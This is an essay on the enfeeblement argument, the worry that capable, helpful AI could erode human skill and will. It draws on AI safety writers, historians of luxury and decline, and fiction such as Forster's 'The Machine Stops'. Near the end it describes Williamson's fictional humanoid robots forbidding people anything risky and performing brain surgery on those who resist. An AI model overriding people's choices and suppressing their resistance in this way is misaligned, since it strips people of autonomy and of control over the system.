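# Does comfort from AI erode human agency? Technological dependence and complacency as a long-run risk

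## The argument and its terms

The enfeeblement argument is the claim that artificial intelligence could ruin the human future while doing exactly what people ask of it. It differs from most work on the long-run dangers of AI, which deals with systems that pursue the wrong goals or people who misuse capable systems. In this scenario, the machines are safe, cheap and very capable, and nobody misuses them. They grow the food, run the hospitals, teach whoever wants to learn and answer questions better than a human expert could, so nobody has to work, study or make a hard decision. Over a few generations, people lose the ability to do these things for themselves, and later (or perhaps earlier) they lose the desire to do them.

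The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that even if researchers overcame every technical obstacle to building AI that reliably benefits people, we would not necessarily be "home free". One of his reasons is that people could become "lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled" while machines manage the whole of civilisation. The phrase alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which sailors taste the lotus fruit and forget that they wanted to go home.

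One objection is that if people would hate to end up helpless, a machine that really served them would hold back. Russell partly agrees. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he said that a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as a parent does once the child is old enough to learn. But exertion is tiring, as Russell observes, and people choose which machines to build. They may settle for designs that care slightly less about humanity's long-term vigour and are slightly more helpful today. If two assistants were otherwise identical, the more immediately helpful one would probably sell better. So the AI in this argument "works" in the sense that it gives people what they ask for now, which may differ from what they would want for themselves in thirty years.

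### Four terms

Agency is the ability and the will to form one's own aims, judge how to reach them, and act on that judgement. A woman exercises agency when she decides to leave the city, works out whether she can afford to live by the sea, and moves there. Even if the move turns out to be a mistake, she has exercised agency because the judgement was her own. Collective agency is a society's ability to set its direction, notice mistakes and correct them.

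Dependence is reliance on something one can no longer do without, replace or repair. A farmer depends on his tractor if, when its software fails and it stops, he cannot fix the software, get another machine or bring in the harvest by hand. Someone who takes the lift every morning but could climb the stairs does not depend on the lift.

Enfeeblement is Russell's word for the loss of human knowledge, skill and vigour when machines do the work. A bookkeeper has been enfeebled in a small way if she used to add long columns of figures in her head but cannot after twenty years of using spreadsheets. Enfeeblement often leads to dependence, but people also depend on many things they never knew how to make, such as antibiotics.

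Hedonistic complacency, a less settled term, is the loss of the desire to make an effort because pleasure and comfort come without it. For example, a man wants to learn the guitar, but every evening the next episode of a show starts before he gets up from the sofa. After a year he still has the guitar and is still able to learn it, but he no longer wants to.

Dependence and complacency can each occur without the other. A farmer who relies on a seed company, but gets up at five and spends his evenings fighting it over prices, is dependent but not complacent. A retired carpenter may watch television all day because he no longer wants to do anything else. He is complacent, but he isn't dependent if he could still build a staircase and would manage well enough if the television broke. So if people become worse at a task after relying on AI, it does not follow that they want less from life, and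 idle people may still be quite competent.

### The six premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People hand more and more tasks to AI.
2. They lose the abilities they do not use, and do not pass them on.
3. People who get what they want without effort stop wanting to act.
4. A society of such people no longer steers itself.
5. The loss is permanent.
6. The resulting future is far worse than others that were open, even if its people are content.

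The argument begins with a long series of small decisions to delegate to AI, each rational on its own, which Grey and Segerie (2025) describe in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey. Someone lets AI find a route, then draft a letter, then plan their finances. Each step makes independent action a little harder, which makes the next delegation more attractive.

Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, one about ability and the other about will. The two probably reinforce each other, since people seldom enjoy what they do badly or practise what they do not enjoy, but either premise could be true alone. Whether a society can lose its agency in this way, and whether it could recover it, are questions about institutions and time. The last premise is a value judgement, so no experiment could settle it. Reports of perfect satisfaction across a population would count against the argument only for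 someone who already thinks that satisfaction is what matters.

### How the idea entered AI safety

Russell (2019) discusses the subject in the last pages of *Human Compatible*, in a chapter called "Problem Solved?". Most of the book is about control, and how to build machines that defer to people because they remain uncertain about what people want. After proposing an answer, he considers what might still go wrong and illustrates it with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops".

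Russell starts from an estimate that the more than a hundred billion people who have lived on Earth have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. This was necessary because written knowledge could not be used until somebody read it, so civilisation could continue only if each generation learned it again. Machines that can both store knowledge and act on it remove that constraint. Russell thinks that once the practical reason to learn has gone, the loss of human knowledge would be very hard to reverse, and humans would become passengers on an endless cruise run by machines.

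He also explains why sensible people would let this happen. A student gains little from spending years acquiring medical knowledge that a machine already has, and society loses almost nothing if she alone doesn't acquire it. But if every student reasons this way, there will be no human doctors. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which individually reasonable choices produce a result that nobody chose. Since the machines might well object and be overruled by "myopic, lazy humans", he looks for a cultural remedy, a movement to make people value autonomy and ability, which he compares to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos.

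The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the loss would be irreversible. Ten years of learning per person is not an outlandish amount, and many countries already school each child for longer. The machines would still hold the knowledge and could presumably teach it patiently. A generation that wanted its competence back could recover a good deal of it. So if the cruise does go on forever, the most likely reason is that the passengers have stopped wanting to leave, and Russell says less about that in his book. He treats laziness as a trait humans have always had, rather than as something that comfort produces.

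He went further in the interview with 80,000 Hours, where he called a humanity without purpose a disaster and placed it alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable biosphere. He argued that grades, honours and Nobel prizes exist because societies needed competent people, and that once the need disappears, these rewards might decay quickly unless people take steps to maintain them. As evidence, he cited children who grow up in the wild, who survive but show no interest in poetry or physics. This is poor evidence because such children have had no language or human company, while people who don't need jobs would still have parents and schools.

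A year after the book, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, included enfeeblement in a classification of risks. The upper tier contains disasters in which somebody deploys an AI that is at odds with human survival and too powerful to stop. The lower tier contains social conditions that make those disasters more likely. One of these, type 2c, is "human enfeeblement", which covers cases where people become physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems. In their example, machines replace most or all human labour, people and institutions grow worse at making decisions, and they then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from a more capable generation. Critch and Krueger name four kinds of AI disaster that this would make more likely, all of them failures of coordination, recognition or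 security. They leave out the fifth kind, deliberate release, which sounds right because enfeeblement would lead people to make more mistakes but would not necessarily make more of them malicious.

They also propose a more modest safeguard than Sparta's. Societies should keep measuring attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, so that people would notice a general decline. They point out that much of the existing research on media technology and health is observational, which makes it hard to establish cause and effect.

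Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, then put enfeeblement among eight "speculative hazards", next to weaponised AI, deception and power-seeking machines. Their account begins with organisations. AI does more and more work faster and cheaper, the pace of the world picks up, and organisations hand over control voluntarily in order to keep up. People lose their economic role and find it hard to win back, so they have few incentives to acquire knowledge or skills. In the end humanity depends completely on machines and can no longer govern itself. (Later writers describe something close to this under the name of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover.)

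The three accounts use the same term but have little else in common. Russell attributes the problem to ease, since learning is hard work that people would rather avoid. Critch and Krueger give the example of people losing their work, and with it the mental and physical exercise it provided. Hendrycks and Mazeika start from competition, which matters in practice because a change in attitude does little to relieve competitive pressure. A company whose staff insisted on doing the accounts themselves would lose customers to one whose staff did not.

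They also disagree about the harm. For Russell, the loss of autonomy and of humanity's accumulated learning is itself the disaster, even if humanity survives. Critch and Krueger call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of human society, but they study extinction and expressly set aside futures in which humans survive without flourishing, partly to avoid a debate about which futures those are. Their study therefore excludes a future in which people remain comfortable but dependent on machines forever. Hendrycks and Mazeika name both a loss of flourishing and a loss of control over the future. They count as existential any risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, so they can treat comfortable dependence as a possible existential risk.

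The will gets the least attention, although whether the loss is permanent seems to depend on it. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026) complains that Russell gives it too little attention. He argues that the deeper danger is an erosion of the capacity to care, by which he means being drawn into things, finding words for what matters, committing oneself without guarantees, and keeping promises with other people. He regards these as skills that need practice, and an AI that settles every ambiguity and always picks the best option takes away the occasions for it. If he is right, premise 3 is partly a special case of premise 2, because wanting is one more ability that fades from disuse. Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he reports no measurements.

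His mechanism is also not quite hedonistic complacency, since it hardly involves pleasure. Grey and Segerie report another related idea, called "ikigai risks" (after the Japanese word for a purpose in life), in which people are safe and comfortable but lack purpose because AI does every meaningful thing better than they can. Those people might badly want to act but see no point in it. A remedy that helps someone who gave up painting because resting is more comfortable may do nothing for someone who gave it up because a machine paints better, and vice versa.

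### What survives when a premise fails

A person can consistently think that each of the argument's six steps is likely and that its conclusion is not. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. This figure may be slightly too low, because loss of ability and loss of will might each be enough to stop a society from steering itself. If so, and if the two are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the total rises to 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.8³, or about 39 per cent. The conclusion is extreme, however, and less extreme outcomes could still be bad.

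If much work is never delegated to AI, because people choose to keep it or the law requires a human to do it, the damage is limited to the trades that do delegate. It could still be serious in a trade where someone must take over when the machine fails.

If abilities instead last, because schools still teach them or people keep them up for fun, the worry is that billions of people will be like the retired carpenter, who still has his skills but no longer uses them. Such a society drifts, but it could still act in an emergency, so it is much harder to believe that the drift would be permanent.

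Without the claim about the will, the argument describes busy, ambitious people who cannot repair what keeps them alive. This may be the easiest of the reduced versions to defend, since it needs no theory of human motivation, and the accounts of Critch and Krueger and of Hendrycks and Mazeika need little more. But these people would want their skills back, and would presumably start relearning them while the machines still worked well enough to teach them.

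Society might still be able to govern itself even if most individuals lose some of their agency. Few people take part in running a country even now, and a small minority who kept their skills and interest might be enough. But many people would still be harmed by living more limited lives than they could have, and there would be reason to worry about what the minority would do with its position.

Critch and Krueger show that even a temporary loss of human agency, lasting perhaps a century or two, could do permanent harm. If a society has forgotten how to handle dangerous technology, a single stroke of bad luck could drive it extinct before it recovers.

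Someone can reject the premise about value and still accept all the others. On hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person and only suffering is bad, a permanent and contented cruise might be a very good outcome. But even a hedonist should care about who maintains the ship, because if nobody aboard can tell whether it still serves its passengers, or do anything about it when it doesn't, their pleasure will last only as long as the machinery keeps working.

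## Luxury and decline: the argument before machines

Long before AI, writers worried that an easy life ruins people. They blamed wealth, peace, learning or an attentive government. Like the enfeeblement argument about AI, they claimed that comfort leads people to lose ability and will, so two thousand years of history might count as evidence for or against that argument. But the older writers often treat three separate claims as one: that luxury weakens armies, that it corrupts morals, and that comfort makes citizens politically passive. Any of these can be true without the others. A rich country could have corrupt judges but excellent soldiers and a politically active public.

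### Luxury, virtue and war

The Roman historian Sallust, in *Catiline's War*, dated his country's decline from the destruction of its rival Carthage in 146 BC. In his account, men who had easily borne hardship and danger found leisure and wealth a burden. They began to crave power and then money, and they became so greedy and ambitious that they put a price on everything and said one thing while thinking another. The next generation learned luxury and greed together, and its young men squandered their own property and coveted other people's. Sallust also claims that avarice weakens the body as well as the mind, which puzzled ancient readers, and one explanation was that moneylenders sit all day.

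The Romans Sallust describes scheme and bribe, and some of them raise armies. He complains that they wanted too much once they had no enemy left to fear, which differs from the worry that AI would make people passive by leaving them with too little desire.

*The Muqaddimah*, written in 1377 by the North African scholar and court official Ibn Khaldun, turned the complaint into a theory of how dynasties rise and fall. The theory rests on *asabiyya*, usually translated as group feeling or solidarity, which makes people ready to fight for one another. Desert life produces plenty of it, because a family there survives only if its kin come when called. A tribe with strong solidarity conquers a rich, settled country and founds a dynasty. The founders remember the desert, and their sons have heard about it from them. The grandsons have known only the city and rely on other people to defend them.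 Ibn Khaldun allows about forty years for each generation, so a dynasty lasts roughly 120 years before a tribe with stronger solidarity replaces it.

Soft living is only part of Ibn Khaldun's explanation of decline. He also thinks rulers naturally keep the glory for themselves. Such a ruler pushes aside the kinsmen who put him on the throne, and then has to pay strangers to fight for him. In the last stage, as ZNetwork's *The Political Economy of Ibn Khaldun's Philosophy of History in the Muqaddimah* summarises it, wasteful consumption bankrupts the regime and the people pay ruinous taxes to support it. All this could happen even if no prince became lazy. The dynasty loses its collective agency because people who would once have acted together no longer have any reason to.

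Four centuries later, the Academy of Dijon held an essay competition on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau won it in 1750 by arguing that the sciences and arts had corrupted morals. In his *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, he traces luxury to idleness and vanity, and says that luxury and learning sustain each other. Part of his explanation is that when a society rewards wit and talent with esteem, people cultivate those and neglect honesty and public duty, so a country ends up with physicists, poets and painters but no citizens.

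Rousseau adds that sitting indoors leaves people physically unable to endure a military campaign. He grants that modern troops are brave on the day of battle, but says that a little snow or the lack of a few comforts can destroy the best army within days. He also makes a political argument, that the arts spread flowers over people's chains and make them "love their servitude".

All three claims appear in one short essay, but nearly all its historical evidence concerns war. Rousseau lists poor peoples who beat rich ones, including the Scythians, the Franks, the Saxons and the Swiss. The list is selective even as military history. His "handful of herring fishermen" who broke the power of Spain were the Dutch, then among the most urban and commercial people in Europe. Even if every example were sound, losing battles would not show that a people had come to love servitude.

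### Being served and being looked after

Later writers made the argument without referring to soldiers. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel imagines two people who fight because each wants the other to recognise him as free. One gives in rather than die, and becomes the other's servant. The master now seems to have everything, and can get a table just by ordering the servant to make one. But he does not respect the servant, so the servant's recognition is worth little to him, and all he does with the table is use it.

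In Hegel's account of master and servant, a servant making a table must learn how wood behaves, put off his own wants until the job is finished, and impose a design on material that resists him. He then sees his own skill in the finished table. Through this work, and through his earlier fear of death, he comes to have a mind of his own, while the master depends on him. Hegel argues that work educates the person who does it and that enjoying the product doesn't. He does not say that the master grows fat or lazy. If a machine makes the table, someone can still enjoy it, but nobody learns from making it.

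In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French politician Alexis de Tocqueville describes a kind of despotism that democratic peoples have to fear. Citizens have become equal and alike, and each is absorbed in his family, his friends and his small pleasures. An immense, mild government provides for their security, manages their business and settles their inheritances. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers life with small rules and takes over one decision after another, until it has relieved people of the trouble of thinking. Tocqueville writes that it would resemble a parent if it prepared citizens for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children. Russell's machine that sometimes refuses to tie your shoelaces is an attempt to build a parent that does prepare people for adulthood.

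Tocqueville calls his citizens industrious as well as timid, and they presumably go to work every morning, but they have lost practice in running things together. He thought elections would not cure this, because people who have given up managing their own affairs will be bad at choosing someone to manage them. His remedies were town government, juries and voluntary associations, where people get used to deciding things with their neighbours. If he was right, it matters less whether AI takes people's jobs than whether it takes over the decisions they make together.

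Friedrich Nietzsche gives the bleakest picture in the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), where his prophet warns a crowd about the "last man", who claims to have invented happiness. The last men still work, because work passes the time, but they make sure it does not tire them. They have given up being rich or poor, and ruling or obeying, because all of these are too much bother. They do not know what longing is. Nietzsche says less than the other writers about how people get like this, remarking only that the soil in which they could plant higher hopes is becoming poor. Unlike the others, though, he shows people wanting this condition. The crowd hears the warning and shouts that it would like to be last men. Nobody has deceived or conquered them, so a critic who calls the result a loss has to explain what is wrong with it beyond the critic's own dislike.

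### Which claim matters for AI

If machines do the fighting, whether citizens can march through snow matters little unless the machines fail. The moral claim applies mainly to whoever controls the machines. Greedy and dishonest rulers of the kind Sallust describes would be a serious danger in a world of powerful AI, but they would be misusing it, and the enfeeblement argument assumes that nobody misuses AI.

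The argument depends on the claim that comfort makes citizens passive, because this claim connects the loss of will to a society that no longer steers itself. It also has the least historical evidence of the argument's claims. Chroniclers recorded who won battles and complained about the morals of the young, but they did not record how many people in a city had stopped caring how it was run. The three authors who describe passivity most closely were a philosopher analysing a relationship, a politician making a forecast and a writer inventing a prophet, and none of them reports a case of it happening to a whole people. As a result, most of the empirical argument about luxury and decline has been about armies.

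### Luxury and industry

The classic defence of luxury came from Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor who lived in London. *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) includes his earlier poem about a rich and powerful hive whose members are vain, extravagant and dishonest. The bees grumble about the dishonesty until Jove makes them all honest, and the economy collapses. Lawyers, locksmiths and makers of fashionable clothes have nothing to do. The remaining bees fight off their enemies bravely but with heavy losses, then fly away to live simply in a hollow tree. Mandeville thinks that a nation may prefer this simple life, but that it cannot have both the virtues of that life and the old hive's greatness.

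He also answered those who feared that luxury would weaken the army. He pointed out that the labouring poor bear most of the hardships of war, and they have too little luxury to be softened by it.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the more attractive case for luxury in "Of Refinement in the Arts", first published in 1752 as "Of Luxury". He thought happiness consists of action, pleasure and rest. Rest is pleasant for a while after exertion, but a lot of it becomes tedious. When trade and the arts flourish, people have things worth working for, and they come to enjoy the work as well as the reward. Their minds become more vigorous. They move to cities, form clubs and talk to one another, which makes them more humane. Hume thought these improvements came together, and doubted that a nation ignorant of astronomy would ever make perfect woollen cloth.

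He answers the three charges separately. On courage, he argues that refined nations lose some ferocity but stay brave and gain discipline. On morals, he argues that a badly designed government and unlimited conquest caused Rome's troubles, and that Sallust and the other Latin writers were wrong to blame luxury. On liberty, he argues that luxury supports it by enriching peasants, tradesmen and merchants, who become too independent to submit to a lord and want laws to protect their property from a king.

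Hume's essay is probably the best reply to Rousseau, but it offers little reassurance about AI. In his account, luxury has good effects because people must work to get it. A weaver who wants a silver watch weaves more cloth, improves his loom and asks questions about dyes. If he can get the watch without weaving, his desire for it no longer leads to industry or knowledge. Hume's political argument also weakens, since merchants and tradesmen could stand up to kings partly because kings needed their wealth. Mandeville's defence has a similar gap. His soldiers stay tough because they are poor, and a society in which machines do all the work might have no labouring poor to recruit.

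Hume's psychology gives more reason for hope. If rest without exertion bores people, they might seek out difficult things to do even when nobody needs them to. Modern experiments on comfort and effort are a better test of this than the history of empires.

### Rich states at war

Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, examined the military claim in "The Fremen Mirage", a 2020 series of essays in the *Collections* on his blog, ACOUP. The series is named after the Fremen, desert warriors in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* whose planet hardens them so much that they overrun an interstellar empire. By the "mirage" Devereaux means the belief that poor, unsettled peoples are tougher and so fight better, conquer their rich neighbours, and then go soft and fall to somebody else.

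Devereaux starts with prehistory. Farming arose in places that were already rich in food, and farmers mostly pushed hunter-gatherers off good land. The first states arose in the richest and most crowded farming regions, and their neighbours had to copy them or submit. Devereaux thinks almost nobody lives on poor land by choice, so if hardship made people militarily superior, the hunters and herders should have kept the best land.

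Devereaux next takes Rome from 390 BC to AD 476, a period he chose to favour Rome's poorer enemies, since it begins and ends with Roman defeats. He lists many non-state peoples whom Rome beat, conquered or wiped out, and seven who succeeded against it, six of them in the last century or so of the period. The tally is crude because it counts each people as one unit whatever its size. A reader also objected that several of Rome's wars in the late second century BC opened with humiliating defeats, and Devereaux replied that Rome went on to win nearly all of them.

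The chronology is more damaging to Sallust's argument. Romans such as Cato the Elder were already complaining about luxury in the second century BC, and Sallust himself wrote about five centuries before the western empire fell, while Rome was still expanding. Shipwrecks, a rough measure of trade, and traces of lead from silver smelting, preserved in Greenland ice, both suggest that Roman wealth peaked between about 100 BC and AD 100. Rome was at its strongest while it was getting richer, and its military decline came after it had become somewhat poorer and more rural. Edward Gibbon helped to make moral decay the popular explanation for Rome's fall, but according to Devereaux, virtually no modern scholar accepts it. Many scholars now think that the Germanic peoples became more dangerous by becoming more Roman. They formed larger confederations under kings, adopted Roman equipment and imitated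 Roman administration.

In Devereaux's account, the idea that luxury causes decline came largely from rich people criticising one another. Herodotus used the Scythians to make a point about the Greeks. Sallust belonged to Caesar's faction and was writing after Caesar's murder, amid civil war. His own gardens in Rome were so lavish that emperors later maintained them. This is a reason not to treat him as a neutral witness, though it doesn't refute him.

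The strongest evidence for the mirage is the steppe nomads, above all the Mongols. Devereaux agrees that they were formidable, but attributes this to particular skills. They hunted on horseback with bows and moved their food supply with them as herds, so daily life was also military training. The forest hunters to their north had harder lives but were weaker in war because they had no horses. The nomads' record is also less impressive than their reputation. In the 2,683 years of Chinese history that Devereaux counts, nomads controlled the whole country for about 98 years and parts of the north for another 540. Counting partial control as half, they ruled for about 13 per cent of the time, or 24 per cent if the Manchu Qing dynasty is included, though its founders were mostly settled farmers.

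Devereaux makes a strong case against the claim that luxury loses wars, but his argument is much weaker evidence that comfortable people stay capable, because few people in the rich states he describes were comfortable. He notes that early farmers may have eaten worse than hunter-gatherers, and that ordinary people in Gaul often lived much like those in wealthier neighbouring societies. When a Roman legion beat a Gallic army, the men on both sides were used to hard lives, but the Romans were better equipped and trained.

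### Testing Ibn Khaldun

Peter Turchin, who began as an ecologist, has tried to find out whether data could confirm any of the theory of solidarity. He takes Ibn Khaldun's *asabiyya* to mean a group's capacity to cooperate. In *Historical Dynamics* (2003), he proposes that this capacity grows on "metaethnic frontiers", where peoples with very different religions, languages and ways of life confront each other. People there need allies, and the differences between neighbouring villages seem trivial compared with their differences from the enemy. Solidarity then declines in the safe interior of the empire they build.

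His simulation, which the tutorial *Model 12* recreates, divides a map into cells and gives each a level of solidarity, S, between 0 and 1. In a cell on a frontier with another empire, solidarity rises by rS(1 − S) at each step, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near 1. In an interior cell, it falls by δS, a fixed share of what remains. If that share were a tenth, solidarity would halve in about seven steps. Empires with high solidarity expand, but expansion enlarges their interior, which lowers their average solidarity until they collapse.

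To test the theory against history, Turchin coded where such frontiers lay in Europe over many centuries and compared them with the places where large states began. He found that large states had tended to begin in regions with a history as frontiers, as the theory predicts.

This supports part of Ibn Khaldun's theory, but perhaps not the part about luxury. The rule in the simulation has no term for wealth or comfort. Solidarity decays because the enemy is far away, and it would decay just as fast whether people were rich or poor. In real empires, safety and comfort usually arrive together, so we cannot tell from a map of frontiers which of them weakens solidarity. The difference matters for AI because, if safety is the cause, keeping people busy will not restore their ability to act together, although a common danger might.

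Critics have also questioned the measurement. A reviewer for Econlib found the idea of a metaethnic community too imprecise to distinguish one from any other large group of people. This is a problem for the test, because whoever draws the frontiers already knows where the empires arose. Other critics hold that a science of history is impossible in principle. Turchin replies in *Toward Cliodynamics* that a theory can make predictions about evidence from the past as well as about the future, and that historians now have enough data to check them.

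A later model of his explains about two-thirds of the variation in where large states arose between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, according to a sympathetic review in Discover. The spread of military technology from the steppe accounts for the largest part of that. This fits fairly well with Devereaux's view that nomads mattered because of their horses and bows, but it provides little evidence about whether luxury weakened anyone.

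### Leisure without labourers

Many people in history never had to earn a living, and not all of them sank into apathy. Sparta, which Rousseau admired for its toughness and Russell recalls in his search for a remedy, is an awkward example for both sides. Its citizens did no farming and practised no trade, because an enslaved population, the helots, worked the land for them. They were a leisured class by ancient standards, and they spent their leisure on military training, partly because they feared the helots. Roman senators were also very rich. Devereaux told a reader that they needed at least a million sesterces to sit in the Senate, yet their families climbed through administrative and military offices over generations to gain power.

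These cases count against the simple claim that people stop wanting to act once they no longer have to work. But Spartans and senators still had rivals, enemies, and workers they had to control. When an old family died out or lost interest, an ambitious one from below could take its place, so a class could look energetic for centuries even if many of its members were not. The people who ploughed, built and cooked every day also kept the knowledge of how to do so. Even the oil-rich states, perhaps the nearest modern comparison, rely heavily on foreign workers.

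A society in which nobody needs to work has no precedent, and this matters most for whether a decline would be permanent. Devereaux points out that decline is often reversible. Rome recovered from the civil wars that Sallust thought were ruining it, and Han China mostly recovered after nearly collapsing. But in both societies, millions of people had kept farming and fighting throughout. Ibn Khaldun's cycle starts again because there is always another tribe in the desert. If machines provided for everyone everywhere, there would be no such tribe. A decline could then last much longer than any in the historical record, though it might also cause less suffering, since there would be no outsiders to invade.

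## Fears of dependence on machines, from writing to robots

The writers on luxury blamed an easy life in general, but other critics blame particular tools. They argue that people who let a tool do a task stop practising it and get worse at it. This claim is easier to check, because one can name the skill and see whether people still have it.

An early fear of this kind was about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth shows his invention of letters to King Thamus and promises that it will improve memory and make people wiser. Thamus replies that inventors are poor judges of their own inventions. He predicts that learners will trust written marks and stop using their memories. He also says they will pick up a great deal without understanding it, and have "the show of wisdom without the reality".

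The charge about false wisdom is more serious, because someone who wrongly thinks he understands a disease has no reason to look it up, while someone who knows he has forgotten a recipe does. Socrates adds that a text gives the same answer whatever one asks it. AI systems answer follow-up questions, which meets that complaint but might also leave people more confident that they understand.

Plato accepts some uses of writing. His Socrates expects a wise man to write for amusement and to store up reminders for his old age. The reminders work because he once knew what they record. On this view, the harm depends on whether people use the aid after learning or instead of learning.

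### Butler and Wells on evolution

The English novelist Samuel Butler applied the worry to machinery in *Erewhon* (1872), which grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", his 1863 article in a New Zealand newspaper. In the novel, a traveller finds a country that has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, because a professor persuaded its people that machines were evolving faster than humans. The professor admits that machines cannot breed by themselves, but he compares them to red clover, which needs bees to reproduce. People reproduce machines by building them, and they build more of the ones that serve them best, so the machines keep improving. He calculates that if every machine vanished, along with the knowledge of how to make them, humanity would die out within six weeks.

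In the argument against machines in Butler's *Erewhon*, dependence grows from millions of sensible purchases as each buyer picks the better machine, so nobody has to be lazy. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe competition creating dependence in much the same way. Butler also presents the opposing view through a second Erewhonian writer, who regards machines as extra limbs and a man with an umbrella as simply a better-equipped man. But even he fears that bodies will dwindle once life puts less pressure on them.

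H. G. Wells built *The Time Machine* (1895) on that fear. His Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets small, pretty people who do no work and lose interest in him within minutes. He decides that "security sets a premium on feebleness". He reasons that hardship had made people strong and clever by killing those who were neither. Once humanity had conquered disease and want, strength brought no advantage, and a strong person would only have fretted with nothing to do. People put their leftover energy into art for a while, and then it ran out.

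The Traveller later calls this theory plausible but only half true. He discovers a second people, the Morlocks, who live underground, run the machinery and eat the Eloi, the pretty people who live above. He concludes that the Morlocks descend from labourers and the Eloi from the rich. He thinks the Morlocks have kept rather more initiative than the Eloi because looking after even very good machinery takes some thought.

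Wells attributes human decline to natural selection, which works over thousands of generations. It can hardly explain a decline over three or four, since a child born into a world of capable AI would inherit much the same brain as her great-grandparents. If she grows up helpless, the cause is how she was raised, and another generation could raise its children differently.

### "The Machine Stops"

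In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. Buttons bring food, music, medicine, a bath and a bed. Vashti, the main character, has no teeth or hair and can barely walk. She knows several thousand people, whom she sees only on a screen. But she keeps busy giving ten-minute lectures on Australian music and listening to other people's lectures, and she never has enough time. The only book in her room, the Book of the Machine, lists which button to press in every situation.

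Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, insists on seeing her in person. As she boards the air-ship, the man in front drops his copy of the Book. At home the floor would have lifted it back to him. Instead of picking it up, he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him, and the passengers walk over the Book.

Kuno tells his mother that he has been outside without a permit. He trained by walking up and down a railway platform until he was tired, and by holding a pillow at arm's length. Then he climbed an old ventilation shaft to the surface. The Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, still worked quickly and thoroughly at this stage. It closed the hole and dragged him back.

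In the following years, the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. People begin to worship the Machine. As each worker learns his own duties better, he understands less of his neighbour's. The engineers who understood the whole system have died, and each of their successors has mastered only part of the full directions they left.

The first faults are small. Gasping sighs spoil Vashti's music, so she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the problem shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it takes no personal complaints, and that the Mending Apparatus committee itself must forward hers "in its turn". Eventually the sighs stop irritating her, and she hears them as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from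 the poetry machine. According to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021), they had long ago accepted "good enough" in the rest of their lives. Once people accept a fault, they judge the next one against it, so life can become much worse without any single change large enough to alarm them.

Then, all over the world, the beds fail to appear. Nobody can get used to doing without sleep, so this time people are angry. They suspect sabotage and want to punish someone. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for its recovery, saying it has treated them so well in the past.

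Until this point, the Machine's own repair system had fixed every breakdown. When that system fails, people have to make the repairs themselves, and none of them knows how. The light dims and the air turns foul. Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, though it is in France. Finally the communication system breaks down and everything stops. Vashti and Kuno die together in the dark, after he tells her that he has met people who live on the surface.

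The characters die because nobody is left who can repair the machine. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell called the story "a pretty good exploration" of enfeeblement and credited Forster with inventing the online lecture course in 1909. He dwells on how little purposeful activity the characters have left, but an equally aimless population would have survived if a few hundred engineers had understood the power station.

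The ending may also fit AI less well than it seems to. An AI system that could do everybody's work could presumably find and fix most of its own faults. If it maintained itself indefinitely, the collapse would never come, and the objection to that world would have to rest on the life Vashti led while everything worked.

The gradual acceptance of faults in Forster's story applies better to AI. Daniel Solove, a law professor writing for TeachPrivacy, thinks it has already begun. He argues that people accept AI text that reads smoothly on a skim but turns out to be hollow, and that they read summaries in place of the original works, much as Forster's lecturer recommends ideas that are second-hand and if possible tenth-hand. Solove offers examples rather than measurements, and people may accept a rough summary simply because they only need the gist. Recording complaints and faults separately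 could help tell the difference. If complaints fell while faults stayed as common as before, people would be adapting as Vashti did.

### Protection and comfort

At the start of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), Underhill is a salesman of clumsy household androids. He finds that a rival firm has opened in his town, staffed entirely by sleek black robots called humanoids. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Their booklet shows a woman hammering wearily at a typewriter, then lying on a beach while a humanoid types for her. They offer free trials and ask for no down payment. That evening, Underhill mends a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails, and he is whistling by the time he finishes.

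However, a hammer can hurt someone, and so can most things that people enjoy. The humanoids forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a later edition that includes the story. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes how they perform brain surgery on people who resist, removing both the urge to resist and any memory of having resisted. It also compares the humanoids' motto to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Taken literally, such a rule requires constant interference, because almost everything people do carries some risk.

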